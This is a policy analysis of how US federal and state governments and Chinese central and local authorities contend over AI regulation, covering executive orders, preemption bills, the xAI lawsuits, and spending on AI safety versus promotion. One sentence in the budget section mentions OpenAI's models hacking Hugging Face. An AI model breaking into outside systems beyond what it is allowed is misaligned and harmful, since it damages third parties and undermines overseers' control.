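American state AI laws remain in force partly because Congress has not overridden them. In December 2025 President Donald Trump tried to limit them through an executive order, but it has not yet stopped any of the state laws on frontier AI. China's central government rarely needs to dispute AI rules with its provinces, because national law already overrides provincial law.

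### The executive order of December 2025

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and does not bind the states. Trump could therefore tell the Justice Department to sue California, but he could not cancel the state's frontier AI law himself. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), lists three objections to state AI laws: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; some laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate conduct outside the state that passed them. The order's stated policy is to sustain US "global AI dominance" with as little regulation as possible.

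| Tool | Instruction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Justice Department creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | Task force created in January; the department has supported xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department publishes it by March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no clear sign of publication since |
| Broadband money | Commerce Department denies some of it to states on the list | Guidance delayed; no known case of a state losing money over an AI law |
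| Other grants | Agencies consider refusing money to states that pass or enforce such laws | No known refusal |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | Draft in July; no clear sign of a final version |
| Disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission considers a national standard that would override state ones | No clear sign of a start; the deadline depends on the Commerce list |
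| Legislation | White House advisers propose a national law | Proposal in March; Congress has not passed one |

The missing list has delayed much of the rest of the order. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that its absence had left the communications commission "in limbo". The commission's standard could affect the frontier laws more than any other tool in the order, because those laws mostly concern disclosure. Publishing the list may be politically awkward, since Republican-led states such as Texas and Utah have AI laws too.

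#### Lawsuits

The attorney general created the task force on January 9 in the Justice Department's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department joined xAI's Colorado suit in April, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation counts this as the task force's first victory, although Jenner & Block noted that the department's press statement did not mention the task force.

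The second case concerns a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Only one state lawmaker voted against the ban. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (The Next Web) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement in August that criticised the ban's reach but took no side on whether the judge should block it. The judge refused to block the ban. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his reasoning that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner.

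In both cases a company sued first, and there is no public sign that the department has started its own case or challenged a frontier law. The Colorado case would be a poor model for challenging a frontier law because it was about discrimination, which the frontier laws don't deal with. An analysis on Mondaq notes that the task force cannot displace a state law unless a court agrees.

In November the Justice Department set up another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil cases, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). It is unclear how the two groups will work together.

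#### Money and agency action

The broadband threat concerns a $42 billion federal programme to connect homes and businesses to the internet, of which about $21 billion remains. Under the original rules, states could spend leftover money on things other than building networks, such as telehealth, cybersecurity and job training, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. The order targets only this leftover money, and only as far as federal law allows.

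In September 2026 the agency in charge decided to spend some of the remainder on homes the first round had missed. One outside estimate puts the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for everything else. The agency will issue guidance on the rest once it knows the actual cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) lists the steps, which could take up to 277 days in all, so states may not learn until mid-2027 whether their AI laws will cost them any of this money. California accepted its broadband funding in November while disputing some federal conditions, but the dispute described in Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026) was over telecoms rules such as net neutrality.

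The FTC missed its March deadline and published a draft statement in July. The agency argues that a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, because federal law bans deceptive business practices and a state that makes a company distort a truthful answer is requiring deception (FTC, 2026). Colorado had already repealed its law by July. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place (EFF, 2026). Even if the FTC is right, its theory would hardly apply to a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan and report accidents.

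States have largely continued to regulate AI. Lawmakers, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously five months after the order. The bills have become narrower, which the article attributes to governors who blocked or resisted broader ones as too hard on the industry. Pressure from within the states may therefore have weakened their laws more than the federal threats did.

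### The three-year bar proposed in the House

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws, but its first recent attempt failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI but would not have created federal safety rules to replace theirs.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have federal duties much like those in the state laws, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. Licensed auditors would audit these developers twice a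 year, and Roll Call reports penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The draft would treat existing laws differently depending on what they regulate. A guide from Trahan's office names the laws in the first three rows of the table. The other rows are based on the draft's exceptions for general laws and for the use of AI.

| State or city law | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Displaced, with similar federal duties in their place |
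| California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Displaced |
| Part of California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content | Displaced |
| New York City's hiring audits and Colorado's new law | Mostly unaffected |
| General consumer protection and nuisance law | Unaffected |

California's case against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it could probably continue, though OpenAI might argue that a suit over its internal tests is really about model development. State attorneys general could also enforce the new federal standards. However, New York's new AI office would have little left to regulate, and California could not adopt the tougher standards that Governor Newsom proposed in November.

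The draft is stricter on audits and fines than any current state law, including Illinois's. But a federal law can also be weakened or left unenforced, and states would have no rules of their own to fall back on. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn today's floor for state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling". A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. The Washington Legal Foundation quotes Anthropic as wanting any preemption read narrowly.

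The sponsors presented the text as a discussion draft that they would revise before introducing it, and there is no clear sign that they have introduced it since. Attention moved to the Senate, where the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that this bill would make developers design products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Companies could challenge a decision in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. No US state has the power to block a release, so replacing state laws with this federal power could leave the public better protected than before, depending on who runs the tests. By mid-September, the negotiators had not settled who would run them or published a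 text. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse.

### Whether the country needs one rule

The most common argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with different state rules. This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for most technologies, because the three frontier laws place their heaviest duties only on large companies and share most of their definitions. No known duty in these laws makes it impossible to obey another. For example, a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's. The laws do duplicate some work, since developers must deal with several state offices, register in New York and pay for an audit in Illinois.

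State rules differ more on everyday uses of AI. An employer that recruits nationally may need a bias audit in New York City, notices in Connecticut, and human review in Colorado. It can comply with all three, but this is harder for a small firm than for Google. The House draft would leave these rules in place and remove those that mainly burden a few rich companies.

There is a principled reason to draw the line there. An employer can follow different rules in different cities, but a developer trains a model once for the whole country. If California required a safety test before release, people in Texas would also get the model late, even though they can't vote for California's legislature. Supporters of national rules have a strong argument here, and the problem will grow if states move from requiring disclosure to actually limiting development.

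National security may be the best argument for limiting local rules. Some tests for weapons risks depend on secret information, and every office that receives confidential reports about a model's weaknesses gives spies another target. These are reasons for federal testing and secure reporting, but Congress could create both and still let states protect whistleblowers and fine companies that mislead the public.

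The first argument for state action is speed. Illinois passed its law about four months after lawmakers introduced an early version in February 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits in October, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They used existing consumer laws, so they did not have to wait for a legislature to act.

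States can also learn from one another's mistakes, and Colorado replaced its first AI law before it could do much harm. But supporters of this argument tend to overlook that the same few developers operate in every state. If Illinois audits make OpenAI more careful, people in California benefit too, so comparing safety in the two states wouldn't show whether the audits worked. States can still compare which offices receive useful reports and which audits find problems, and Congress could copy the better ones.

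The objection that Congress has not acted is harder to answer. Displacing state laws before a federal replacement exists would leave nobody in charge, which may be why the 2025 moratorium attracted only one vote. Many state officials would welcome a national law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to create a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The sensible course is probably to set minimum federal standards for frontier models and let states exceed them, at least until Congress has shown that it will keep those standards up to date.

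### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Companies can also challenge a state law directly by arguing that it violates the Constitution. The most important test so far for AI disclosure laws is xAI's case against California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems offered in the state, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. It covers models released since the start of 2022.

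*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains xAI's two claims against the law. One relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property, and xAI argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret. The claim depends largely on whether a company could reasonably have expected to keep the information private. xAI has a point about older models, because it trained some of them before the law existed.

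The weakness in xAI's lawsuit is that AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define how detailed it must be. OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly general summaries without suing. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would reveal something valuable when its rivals' did not.

xAI's other claim could affect many more laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply an easier test when a state makes a business disclose facts that are "purely factual" and uncontroversial. xAI says this test should cover only advertising, or only speech that proposes a sale. Under that view, states would have to meet a harder test for many disclosure rules, possibly including those in the frontier laws and others on finance, health and the environment.

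A federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues, and xAI appealed. In July 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the appeals court to uphold that refusal. He argued that the summaries the law requires help customers choose between AI products and are therefore "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Refusing an injunction is not a final decision, so xAI could still win the case if it loses this appeal.

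California's frontier law, SB 53, is less open to a trade secrets challenge than AB 2013 because it lets developers black out trade secrets. It may be more open to a free speech challenge, because it requires developers to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, which is partly a matter of opinion, while AB 2013 requires a factual list of data sources. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A company challenging SB 53 would probably start with that ruling. California would reply that the risk of a model helping to build a weapon is a technical question, and that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods.

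### How China's central government limits local AI rules

Chinese cities face tighter limits than American states, and companies rarely have to go to court to enforce those limits. A local congress must file each regulation with the national legislature's standing committee, which can annul any regulation that violates national law.

Other national laws restrict the tools a city can use. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a local licence may not keep out goods or services from elsewhere in China. Shanghai would probably break this rule if it created a safety licence for chatbots and used it to exclude a Beijing company's model. The rule resembles the US ban on state laws that discriminate against interstate trade. A local regulation may impose fines but may not take away a company's business licence. Local technical standards are meant for special local needs, such as climate or customs,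 few of which apply to chatbots.

National rules on AI itself limit cities further. A city that wanted a stricter test for dangerous abilities would have to fit it around the national filing system. It could much more easily pay companies for passing the national test, as Chongqing does. The central government therefore limits how far cities can lower safety standards to compete, and how far they can raise them.

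### Local trials before national laws

China's central government often tries a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally. Under the Legislation Law, the national legislature can suspend part of a law in a chosen area for a fixed period. It is then supposed to amend the law if the trial works or restore the old rule if it doesn't. In 2013, for example, it suspended some approval requirements for foreign investors in a new free-trade zone in Shanghai, and in 2016 it extended the lighter system to the whole country.

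In China, AI safety rules have mostly passed from the national government to the cities. National rules on recommendation algorithms called for graded supervision in March 2022, months before Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws promising to supervise AI by category and grade. The cities were more likely following the national government than setting an example for it. National measures on generative AI adopted the same principle in 2023, but the cities had little working experience to pass on, since neither has clearly published its risk tiers.

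No national AI rule has clearly copied a safety provision from a local law. The closest case is China's regulation of self-driving cars. Shenzhen's 2022 law set out how these cars could be approved and who pays after a crash, and national ministries began their own approval pilot in late 2023. It is uncertain how much the ministries took from Shenzhen, because several other cities were also running road tests. Local trials of cars are also easier to learn from than local trials of language models. A city can restrict a car to certain streets and count the crashes, but a chatbot launched in one city can be used across the country the same day.

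China does not yet appear to have a comprehensive national AI law. The State Council planned in 2023 and again in 2024 to send a draft to the national legislature, but its 2025 plan replaced this with a looser goal of advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Chinese scholars have published model drafts, which have no legal force. Regulators have issued separate rules on subjects such as generative AI and labelling. This approach lets them respond quickly to each new product, but no single law deals with the most dangerous abilities of advanced models.

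Guangdong's draft regulation may give national lawmakers a fuller example to study. The province has many AI companies, so officials could learn whether its rules work for both large and small developers.

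## What research and budgets show about industrial policy and safety

Within the limits of national law, a state or city decides how strictly to regulate AI companies and how generously to support them. Researchers have studied similar choices for decades, mostly in pollution control, and found that competition for industry can make rules stricter or looser. Budgets are also useful evidence because they show how many people a government is willing to pay to enforce a law.

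### How the pursuit of growth can weaken rules

A company that is able to move can make governments compete for it. Every state might accept a strict rule if all the others had it too, but none wants to lose jobs by going first. Economists call the feared result a race to the bottom.

The fear that regulation drives away jobs has some basis. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) studied American counties that failed federal air quality standards and so had to regulate factories more strictly. Over 15 years, these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, relative to counties that met the standards. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, but local officials still lost them.

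It is less clear that governments respond by competing to weaken regulation. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), David Konisky found that US states adjusted their enforcement of pollution law to match the states they compete with for investment, whether those states' enforcement became stricter or weaker.

Chinese cities compete mainly by offering money and help, because the filing rules are national. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Zhang (2024) cites research that found regional governments were competing excessively over AI.

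Governments also depend on taxes from the AI industry. AI-related revenue is supporting California's budget, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget*. The state's forecast of tax revenue over three years rose by $18 billion between January and June 2026, though AI may not account for all of the increase. California heavily taxes the incomes of highly paid residents, including their gains on shares, so it would lose money if AI researchers left, even if their employers kept selling there. Despite this dependence, lawmakers used the same budget to raise taxes that affect the technology industry, extending the sales tax to downloaded software and prolonging a cap on business tax credits.

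Lobbying works partly because the costs of a safety rule fall on a few companies that know exactly what they stand to lose, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. The weakening of SB 1047's successor and of New York's RAISE Act fits this pattern. Companies can also lobby for regulation, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they backed the Illinois audits. A large company may support a rule it can easily afford to follow, especially if complying would be too expensive for a rival.

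The last mechanism concerns officials' careers. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou's *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) found that Chinese provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster. An official who expects to be promoted for growth has little reason to suspend a successful local chatbot. However, *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, found no evidence that the party gave officials higher rank for growth. Connections, education and success in collecting revenue mattered more. Neither paper covers AI. Even if growth doesn't lead to promotion, an official who needs revenue might still favour a local AI company.

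### Angela Zhang's account of lenient regulation

Angela Zhang gives the fullest argument that China's industrial goals weaken its AI rules. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data, buys their products and sets policy for them. Because it has so many interests in the industry's success, she argues, the government is not strongly committed to strict regulation. China's weak economy and American limits on chip exports made it even less willing to impose strict rules.

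In her view, AI laws in China work largely as signals. They tell investors, courts and officials that the government wants the industry to grow, and they get those groups to work together. Her best evidence is how the 2023 measures on generative AI changed between April and July:

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI output | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take appropriate steps |
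| Retraining a model that produces illegal content | Within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Services not offered to the public | Not clearly excluded | Exempt |

The local AI laws in Shenzhen and Shanghai left their risk categories undefined, apparently to avoid holding the industry back. She concludes that the risk assessments and ethics reviews in such laws often seem to be formalities. But she also suggests that the gaps may reflect caution about higher authorities rather than favouritism towards companies, because cities may not want rules that a future national AI law would contradict. This explanation has become less convincing as the national law has failed to appear.

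Other scholars describe the same rules more favourably. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* finds that the government has tried both to control risks and to encourage innovation, and that the tension between these aims shows in the text of the 2023 measures. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run China Daily, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues that Chinese regulators respond quickly to specific problems as they arise. Zhang Linghan had written in 2023 that the greatest insecurity lay in failing to develop AI, which Angela Zhang quotes with approval.

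Later events support both sides. Angela Zhang wrote in early 2024 that nobody had yet used the new laws to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for infringing people's rights. Enforcement campaigns have since removed thousands of products, but the known cases mostly concern content and labels, where she expected the state to be strict. The April 2026 national rules on human-like chatbots fit her account less well. According to a University of Cologne blog, they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. They also restrict a popular product for reasons that go beyond political control.

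Her answer, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, is to predict that Chinese regulation will go through a relaxed phase, a sudden crackdown and then another relaxed phase, as it did for Alibaba and Tencent. She may be right, but almost any evidence would fit the theory unless it also predicts when the phases will change.

She makes a more useful prediction about safety, that lenient rules may help Chinese companies in the short term but regulators could fall behind the technology and fail to prevent accidents. If so, crowding out would become visible only after a disaster.

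### How industrial policy can strengthen rules

A large market can raise standards beyond its own borders. David Vogel named this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later let other states copy them. Carmakers wanted to keep selling in California, so they built cleaner cars, and some then had a reason to want the same rules elsewhere.

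An AI developer can avoid a state's safety rule by moving its offices if the rule covers only companies based there, but not if it covers every developer that sells there. Suppose the rule costs a developer $10 million a year, moving would cost $5 million a year, and customers in the state bring in $600 million. Under the first kind of rule, the developer saves $5 million a year by leaving. Under the second, it would have to stop selling in the state, giving up $600 million to save $10 million.

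Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020), about the European Union, adds other conditions. The government must have the expertise to enforce its rules, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for each place. Frontier AI partly meets the last condition. A developer trains a model once, and a safety framework published online for California can be read anywhere. But the developer can switch off a feature for users in one state more easily than a carmaker can change an engine for them.

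Relying on the California effect has two problems. Congress allowed California's car standards, and it could forbid the state's AI rules. The effect can also spread a weak standard, as when New York replaced its broader definition of a reportable incident with California's.

A city that buys a lot of AI can insist on safety tests before it signs a contract, but it has less bargaining power if it has already promised to buy. The 2021 draft of Shenzhen's AI law would have required city departments and state-owned companies to lead in using AI and to give it priority in purchasing, according to Deng in *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*.

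#### Public computing in California and New York

A public computing centre could give outsiders the chips they need to check what companies tell the state. California and New York have each planned one.

CalCompute is still being planned. In December 2026, its consortium was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The members are unpaid, and the consortium will dissolve after it reports to the legislature, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. The report is due on January 1, 2027. If the University of California hosts the centre, the university may accept private donations for it. These could include money from AI companies, which would be awkward if researchers used the centre to test those companies' models.

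New York's version, Empire AI, already has machines. Governor Hochul proposed it in January 2024, and that year's budget included a $275 million state investment, according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*. A $7 million equipment donation from the Simons Foundation, a charity, allowed the project to start within six months, Newsday reported. A second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026 with 11 times the training capacity of the first, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). A permanent centre in Buffalo should follow by the end of 2027.

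Empire AI is a research programme, not a testing laboratory. More than 300 projects in fields such as healthcare, climate science and cybersecurity were waiting to use Beta. Empire AI's computing director mentioned "more trustworthy AI systems" as one possible benefit, but the governor's office did not say how many projects concern AI safety.

Researchers could use a public computing centre to study models with public weights, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did when it retrained several of them to test for deception, but they would need the company's permission to examine the inside of a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A centre would help most with safety if the state also gave researchers a right of access to closed models, which none of the three US frontier laws does.

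#### Technical staff

A place with a large AI industry has more experts to hire, but public salaries make hiring them difficult. California's budget gives the attorney general about $275,000 for each new post under SB 53, which has to cover more than salary. Leading developers offer senior researchers several times that amount.

### Companies that moved or withheld products

Uber is the clearest case of a company moving because of a state AI rule. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the road in San Francisco without the testing permit California required. Uber argued that the cars didn't count as autonomous because a person sat ready to take over. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent its fleet to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed it and mocked California's bureaucracy.

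In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey then suspended Uber's tests in the state. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the safety driver, who was not watching the road, but it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

California did not lower its standard in response to Uber's move, although the case looks like a race to the bottom. Uber applied for the permit and resumed testing in the state within months. The move was also unusually easy, because the rule applied to tests on California's roads and Uber could test on other roads.

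Companies threaten to leave more often than they leave. OpenAI warned Scott Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no such plans, and its agreement with the attorney general a month later included a promise to stay in the state.

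Companies have more often withheld a product than relocated. Since 2008, Illinois law has let people sue companies that collect face scans without consent. Google left Illinois and Texas out when it launched a feature that matched users' selfies to paintings, Sony does not sell its robot dog in Illinois, and Meta switched off some camera effects in Illinois and Texas in 2022. Some employers also stopped using automated hiring tools in New York City.

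These losses were small, and residents may reasonably prefer to do without a selfie feature that scans their faces. Withholding a leading chatbot from California would be a much bigger step, because the developer would lose customers in the country's most populous state and many of its own employees could not use the product at home.

### Money and staff

The sums below are at different stages. A government may announce a plan, budget money for it and later spend only part of that money. California's 2025 budget, for instance, included money for a chip design centre in Sunnyvale that is no longer going ahead, and the state has taken back the remaining funds. Budgeted posts may also be unfilled.

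Most of the California figures come from the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from April, includes the Department of Technology's request and recommends approving it. The figure for New York's share of Empire AI comes from CNYBJ, a regional business journal. The voucher figures come from policies that Shenzhen published in late 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

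| Item | Purpose | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Enforcing SB 53 | $2.2 million and 8 posts | In the 2026–27 budget |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receiving SB 53 reports | $618,000 and 2 posts | In the 2026–27 budget |
| California Department of Technology | Reviewing SB 53's definitions | 1 post, plus $360,000 once | Requested |
| California's business development office | Attracting and keeping technology companies | $400,000 and 1 post | In the 2026–27 budget |
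| New York's share of Empire AI | Public computing | Up to $340 million | Committed over several years |
| Shanghai vouchers | Cheaper computing for AI users and developers | 600 million yuan ($84 million) | Announced |
| Shanghai's AI investment fund | Shares in companies | 22.5 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) | Size of the fund |
| Shenzhen vouchers | Cheaper computing for training models | Up to 500 million yuan ($70 million) a year | Announced maximum |

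Computing vouchers and investment funds are not directly comparable with salaries. A voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting chips, so the cost to the city depends on how many companies use one. An investment fund may get its money back or make a profit.

Even with these differences, AI promotion is clearly on a larger scale than safety work. Empire AI's $40 million Beta machine cost as much as 14 years of SB 53 funding for California's attorney general and emergency office. The emergency office received slightly more money to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations than to receive reports of dangerous AI. The ten SB 53 posts at the two offices are also a tiny part of their staff. The attorney general's department was due to have 6,093 positions and the emergency office 1,914, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee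 No. 5 Agenda* (2026) from March.

That comparison is a little unfair, because SB 53 covers very few companies and two people can read a handful of reports. But none of the listed duties includes testing a frontier model. Lawmakers settled this budget in June 2026, before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The governor's next budget, due in January 2027, will be a better sign of whether the state intends to fund the tougher standards he proposed in November.

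The figures also leave out some enforcement. The attorney general brought the OpenAI case under older laws, so lawyers outside the eight SB 53 posts may be working on it. The budget gives the same department another $1.2 million a year and four posts to enforce a separate AI transparency law, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (May 2026).

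SB 53's safety provisions have advanced further than its promotional ones. The enforcement offices have budgeted posts, while the June budget summary lists no item for CalCompute under the agency responsible for it, though the consortium's money may be elsewhere in the budget. In Shenzhen and Shanghai, by contrast, promotion advanced and the local risk rules stalled.

Developers' fees will help to fund DIGIT, New York's AI office, so a small appropriation would not necessarily mean a weak regulator. In Shanghai, the main safety spending would be inside the budgets of Shanghai AI Laboratory and the cyberspace office. The available estimate for the laboratory covers all its work, from building models to testing them, and the cyberspace office also polices the rest of the internet. Dividing the city's AI spending neatly into promotion and safety would therefore be misleading.

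### Why larger subsidies and more rules go together

California, New York, Shanghai and Shenzhen all promote AI heavily and have AI laws, but this does not show that promotion is harmless to safety. A place with many AI companies has more to promote and more to regulate, so subsidies and rules would tend to rise together even if subsidies weakened the rules.

Suppose that every ten AI companies in a state lead it to adopt three safety rules, and every $100 million in subsidies leads it to drop one. A state with 50 companies and $500 million in subsidies adopts 15 rules and drops five, leaving ten. A state with ten companies and $100 million in subsidies adopts three and drops one, leaving two. The state with the larger subsidies has five times as many rules, even though subsidies led it to drop more of them.

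Illinois has few leading AI developers and the strictest audit requirement, but its small industry may not be the reason for the strictness. Illinois also acted last and could build on two existing laws. Three frontier laws are too few to separate these causes statistically.

The timing of rules and funding can also be misleading. A serious accident may lead a government to pass a strict rule and fund a laboratory in the same year, even if neither decision affected the other. A government may also offer a subsidy to make a new rule easier for companies to accept.

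Greenstone dealt with a similar problem by comparing polluting and cleaner industries in the same places as the rules changed. The United States has too few frontier developers for that method, but China has more than 2,000 filed or registered AI services. A researcher could compare services in the same city that committed similar violations, and see whether those with money from the city's investment fund received lighter penalties. Companies that attract public investment may have better lawyers, so following the same companies before and after the city bought shares in them would be more revealing.
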